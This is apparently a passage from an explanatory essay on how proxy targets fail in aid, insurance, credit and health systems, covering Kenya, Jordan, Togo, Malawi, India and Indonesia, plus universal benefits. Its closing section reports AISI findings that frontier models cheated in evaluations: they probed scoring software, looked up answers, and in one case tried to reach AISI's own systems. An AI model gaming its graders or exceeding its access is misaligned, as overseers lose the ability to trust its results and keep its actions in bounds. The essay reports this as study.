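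Whether the 2025 programme changed farmers' decisions remains an open question. Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* (2025) states that the forecasts helped farmers adjust their planting. But PxD registered a study of the programme to examine, among other things, whether farmers remembered, understood and used the messages, and whether the messages affected costs and harvests. The 38 million figure is the number of people who were sent a text, and neither that number nor the forecasts' accuracy shows that anyone's income became higher or steadier.

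More than 100 million Indian farmers depend on the monsoon, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative, so most of them did not get the forecast texts. Farmers without a phone could not receive them, and those who can't read would have needed a voice message or someone's help. The researchers also left out areas where dry spells often follow the first rains, or where onset dates vary a lot over short distances. Forecasts are less reliable in these areas, but farmers there face some of the greatest risk of a false start to the monsoon.

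Some farmers receive the forecast but can do little with it. It gives the same onset date for every crop, so farmers still have to work out what the date means for the variety they have. Malawi's drought model got the variety wrong. Farmers in Telangana who got bad news could partly make up for a smaller crop with other business, but that takes money or a nearby market. A tenant whose landlord chooses the crop, or a family with only saved rice seed to plant, may be able to change only the sowing date.

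## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Each system in the table below, including Kenya's insurance and Jordan's cash transfers, optimised one quantity to serve a need that is harder to measure. The fourth column gives the step where the quantity stopped matching the need, which may be the target, the data, the prediction, the decision rule, or the action meant to improve someone's life.

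| System | Need | Optimised quantity | Where they parted | Size of the gap | Who noticed | Corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health premiums, Kenya | A premium the family can afford | Predicted consumption | Prediction, decision rule | Too high for 80% of the poorest (rebuilt model) | Consultants, then journalists | No, only promised |
| Cash transfers, Jordan | Aid for the poorest families | Household score | Target (who counts as family) | Unknown | Human Rights Watch | Unclear; formula since changed |
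| Satellite maps | Aid for the poorest areas | Asset index | Target, prediction | 8 of Sri Lanka's 25 poorest areas missed | Researchers | Only in simulations |
| Phone-based aid, Togo | Cash for the rural poor | Proxy means test score | Prediction, action | 53% of poor phone users missed | The team that built it | No; payments ended in 2021 |
| Phone-based credit | Borrowers better off | Repayment | Target | Well-being 0.28 standard deviations higher when a Nigerian lender approved people it would have refused | Researchers | No |
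| Eye screening, Thailand | Sight saved | Agreement with specialists | Decision rule, action | Over a fifth of photographs rejected | Researchers in the clinics | Partly |
| Calls to mothers, India | Healthier mothers and babies | Weeks of listening | Target | Not measured | The charity's staff | Only in simulations |
| Clinic advice, Kenya | Healthier patients | Fewer red alerts | Action | 13% fewer treatment errors in the notes, no clear effect on patients | Trial researchers | Open |
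| Drought insurance, Malawi | Money when drought brings hunger | Modelled number of people affected | Data | 20,594 people against 6.5 million | The government | Yes, eight months late |
| Monsoon forecasts, India | A safe sowing date | Average forecast error | Target | Avoided | Researchers, before launch | Yes |

### Sorting the faults

If each model had predicted its target perfectly, most of Kenya's overcharging would have disappeared, and Togo would have missed far fewer poor phone users. The other three cases would remain because their models have the wrong target. Lenders would still refuse people who would gain from a loan, a map of Sri Lankan assets would still leave out eight areas, and Jordan would still count a mother of three as a household of one.

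Some of the other faults appear in more than one case. Malawi's maize setting was out of date, and so was the survey behind Kenya's premiums. Compressed predictions matter for Kenya's bills but not for Jordan's ranking. The quality gate in the Thai clinics weighted errors badly because it penalised wrong grades but not wasted journeys. People also responded to the scores: Jordanians registered cars in a neighbour's name, Kenyan borrowers ran more money through their accounts to raise their limits, and clinicians learned to clear alerts.

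Those responses are the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The clinicians' notes at the Kenyan clinics, which grew longer, may also involve the causal form. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against an imperfect grader, gives answer length as an example of the causal form. Longer answers may be better because they are more informative, but selecting for length alone produces long answers that are no better.

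The regressional form occurs wherever an agency selects on a noisy score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of rational agents, calls it seemingly the easiest form to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". That means pulling each score toward the average according to how noisy it is, which a least-squares formula already does. An agency that pays the lowest scorers will therefore find them about as poor as it expected, but the same adjustment makes the poorest households look better off than they are, which is why poor Kenyans are overcharged.

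None of the ten cases is a clear example of extremal Goodhart, in which strong optimisation pushes a system outside the range where its proxy worked. For example, paying the lowest-scoring fifth of existing villages is fairly mild selection, and the agency can't create a village with an extreme score.

Three of the cases are failures of specification in the strict sense, which requires a stated need, an optimised quantity and evidence that the two diverged. They are Jordan's definition of a family, the Sri Lankan asset map, and Togo's test score when used to judge whether the cash helped. The last two come from research, and no agency is known to have acted on them. Credit scoring would be a fourth, but most lenders never promised to make borrowers better off. If "specification" covers everything people write down before a system runs, Kenya's billing rule, Thailand's quality gate and Malawi's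 maize setting also count. The calls to mothers and the clinic advice remain unproven as failures, and the monsoon team changed its target in time to avoid one.

### Rival explanations

Small budgets and small payments explain much of the failure. Jordan had 120,000 places for more than 400,000 applicants, so no formula could have served them all. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* simulates transfers in 34 countries that are home to 76% of the world's extremely poor people. In one simulation, a programme chose households by proxy means test and paid them a typical amount, about a fifth of what the average poor person consumes. It could not reduce poverty very far on any budget, because the payments were too small to lift more than a few households over the poverty line.

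Extra money could also go into data instead of payments. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) simulates this choice with a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Surveying a household costs $13 and paying it costs $100, both adjusted for local prices. If the aim is to reach as many poor households as possible, a programme with data on 20% of households and money to pay 5% divides its budget about right. If a dollar is instead worth eight times as much to someone with half the consumption, the same programme should pay fewer households and survey more. So an agency can't tell whether it needs more data or more money for payments until it decides how much more weight to give the poorest households.

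Political choice matters most in Kenya, where the government was preparing the launch amid protests over the cost of living. Africa Uncensored quotes a recommendation to focus on short-term "risk management" ahead of a more accurate model. Politics can explain why the government went ahead despite the consultants' warning. But the newsrooms' plain regression overcharged the poor without any political adjustment, so the direction of the errors doesn't need a political explanation. Lighthouse Reports describes many of its findings as endemic to the method.

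Weak services explain much of the trouble in Thailand, where perfectly accurate grading would not have brought patients any closer to a specialist, and much of Togo's failure to reach people without phones. Both conditions were known, though, and a designer who ignores known conditions has still specified the system badly.

The strongest competing explanation for these failures is ordinary prediction error. Lighthouse Reports cites a study for Australia's aid agency in which proxy means tests missed between 44% and 71% of poor households in four countries, so Kenya's 39% is not unusual. The error is also hard to reduce. *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025) notes that more flexible machine learning often improves targeting only modestly. In the 34-country simulation, removing a tenth of the training data raised the cost of reaching a given poverty rate by only 1%. Prediction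 error explains most of what went wrong with Kenya's premiums and Togo's selection of phone users, but it can't explain the loans or Jordan's household of one.

### How people found the gaps

The Kenyan audit, which took more than ten months, compared predicted consumption with recorded consumption. A perfect predictor would therefore have passed, even if it billed a woman who had just broken her leg according to how she lived the year before. Human Rights Watch's interviews in Jordan, by contrast, exposed a bad definition that no check of predictions would reveal, but they could not show how many families it affected.

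Randomised trials come closest to measuring whether people are better off, but only for those who take part. Togo's trial included nobody without a phone. Small effects and rare harms are also hard to detect in a trial, as they were in the one at the Kenyan clinics. The Indian trial did not establish whether the charity should have phoned other women.

Researchers in the Thai clinics saw burdens that accuracy figures leave out, but not what became of patients who never reached a specialist.

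People noticed the model's error in Malawi because millions were visibly short of food. The government might have accepted the result if the model had counted two-thirds of them. An overcount would have brought Malawi extra money and given it little reason to complain.

These ten are also all systems that someone examined. Lending apps whose records researchers could never access are missing, so the table can't show how often such systems fail.

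### Remedies with some evidence

The most direct remedy is to measure the outcome itself on a random sample. With n interviews, the margin of error for a share p is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

so 400 interviews would show what share of recipients had gone hungry to within five percentage points. At $13 each, they would cost about $5,200. A full consumption interview costs more, and interviewing neighbours in the same villages requires a larger sample. Malawi's household survey found the wrong maize setting in this way. Detecting a small effect takes far more: the Togo team needed 9,511 interviews.

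Agencies can also publish how they weigh one error against another. In the SAFE procedure for satellite maps, for instance, an agency first sets the share of eligible places it is willing to miss. The evidence for this remedy comes from simulations like the Ethiopian one, which show that the weights can reverse a decision. It is not known whether publishing the weights has improved a real programme.

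Kenya's design relies on appeals, but these would not work everywhere, since a mother who never got a call has nothing to appeal against. Neither Kenya nor Jordan appears to have published how many appeals succeed.

### Letting villagers choose

Indonesia's national cash programme chose recipients using both local leaders' lists and a formula. The World Bank estimated that in 2005–06 the programme paid 45% of its money to families who weren't poor and missed 47% of the poor. More than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of anger over the lists.

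In *Targeting the Poor* (2012), Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to test three ways of choosing who should get a one-time payment of about $3, a little more than a day's wage. The experiment covered 640 neighbourhoods, averaging 54 households each, in three provinces.

In 209 neighbourhoods, officials went door to door recording 49 indicators, and a formula fitted to each district picked the households with the lowest predicted consumption. The formulas had an average R² of 0.48. In 214 other neighbourhoods, residents met and ranked every household. A facilitator took name cards in random order, asked which of the first two households was better off, and hung both cards on a string running from "poorest" to "most well-off". The remaining cards were added one at a time, each in its place in the ranking. The process took about an hour and 40 minutes. The lowest-ranked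 households got the money, up to a quota that nobody at the meeting knew. The remaining 217 neighbourhoods used a hybrid, in which residents ranked everyone and officials then applied the formula to the households at the bottom of the list.

When poverty was defined as consumption below about $2 a day, the formula misclassified 30% of households and the other two methods about 33%, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Most of the extra mistakes involved households near the poverty line, and residents were at least as good as the formula at finding the very poor. In simulations with larger monthly payments, the choice of method made no significant difference to the poverty rate.

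People were much happier with the residents' lists. Neighbourhood heads called the method appropriate in 94% of places where residents chose, compared with 57% where the formula did. Complaint boxes held an average of 1.7 complaints in the formula neighbourhoods and about 1.1 fewer where residents chose. But complaints can greatly undercount errors, and few people would complain about $3. The formula missed roughly eight poor households in a typical neighbourhood.

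Alatas and colleagues then compared each list with several measures of who was poor. Before the experiment, they had asked a sample of households to rank one another in private and to rate themselves.

| Rank correlation of the list with | Formula | Residents | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption per person | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Neighbours' private rankings | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| The neighbourhood head's ranking | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
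| Households' ratings of themselves | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Residents seem to have ranked people differently from the formula because they meant something else by poverty. Ignorance about consumption is probably not the main reason, since their private rankings contained information about consumption that the formula's score lacked. Among households with the same consumption per person, they ranked widows as poorer, and large families and those with well-connected relatives as better off. Alatas and colleagues suggest that residents were thinking about a family's capacity to earn and to cope with a bad year.

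The three-point difference in errors counts as error only if consumption is the right target. By the residents' own standard, the formula made more mistakes. A government may still prefer consumption, for example to judge distant villages by the same measure, but it would then be overruling the people it wants to help.

Favouritism didn't explain the results either. In half of the meetings, the neighbourhood head chose who could attend, up to a limit of seven people, and the error rate was no different. Local leaders and their relatives were less likely to get the money when residents chose the recipients than when the formula did. Tiredness may have mattered more, since residents seemed to make more mistakes with the last cards than with the first. Residents' meetings cost $65 per village, compared with $146 for the formula and $166 for the hybrid.

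With $3 at stake, leaders had little reason to cheat. But politicians in some Kenyan counties steered the lists for an earlier health subsidy, and Alatas and colleagues warn that people may learn to manipulate the process over time. Later comparisons are less favourable to community choice. In a second Indonesian trial, Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues found that letting families apply for themselves reached poorer people than the formula did, at a lower administrative cost. In Bangladesh, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) found proxy means tests more accurate than either community selection or phone records (*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*). They estimate that phone records would still be the best choice for up to 30% of countries' programmes, because they cost little when an agency must screen many people to pay a few. But an earlier summary of the study describes detailed consumption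 surveys of 5,000 households, and judging accuracy by consumption favours a formula built to predict it.

### Paying everyone

A universal benefit needs no score, so no formula can exclude anyone and nobody gains by hiding assets such as a motorbike. It also avoids the anger that lists of recipients caused in Indonesia. The objection to a universal benefit is its cost. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* estimates the yearly cost of reducing extreme poverty (living on less than $2.15 a day, in 2017 prices adjusted for purchasing power) from 13% of people to 1% in each of its 34 countries. The figures in the table are calculated from the paper's total of $211 billion and the ratios it reports.

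| Method | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of every household's consumption | $52 billion |
| Payments tailored to visible traits | $211 billion |
| One payment size per country, for selected households | about $290 billion |
| Payments set by area alone | about $310 billion |
| The same payment for everyone in a country | about $370 billion |
| $2.15 a day for everyone | about $1,100 billion |

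Paying everyone in a country the same amount costs about 75% more on average than the best feasible targeting, but the difference varies widely between countries. In some of the poorest countries, where most people are below the poverty line, universal payments cost little more than targeted ones, so the case for avoiding a targeting formula is strong. In countries with few poor people, most of the money would go to people who don't need it. The last few poor households are also the hardest to find, and eliminating extreme poverty would take something close to a basic income.

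Comparing targeted with universal benefits assumes that there is enough money to pay everyone. If Jordan had spread the funds for 120,000 households over 400,000 applicants, each would have received less than a third of the usual payment. Universal charges also affect the poor differently from universal benefits. Kenya's old health fund charged every informal worker the same fee, which fell hardest on the poor, so dropping the formula would help them only if taxes covered the difference.

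### AI agents that game their grading

AI developers call a related problem reward hacking, in which a model in training finds an unintended way to earn a high score. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside adversarial Goodhart, in which a model manipulates its grader, because its models were too weak to do this. By 2026 models were trying to, according to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reports that every model checked for cheating attempted it in cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for answers or probing the scoring software. When a setup mistake made one task impossible, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. Models asked about their cheating afterwards described it as wrong less than half the time.

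In those tests, the optimiser looked for the loophole. In most of the ten systems here, people chose the proxy and the model applied it as instructed, so the two problems need different checks. AISI looks for cheating in records of what the agent did. A complete record of Kenya's formula would show only 43 weighted answers and a correct sum, so finding the fault requires asking the household what it can afford. Kenya's clinics most resemble the agents' situation, but there the clinicians learned to satisfy the grader. If one model wrote a clinic's notes and another graded them, the clinic would need to check the writing model's behaviour as well as the patients' health.
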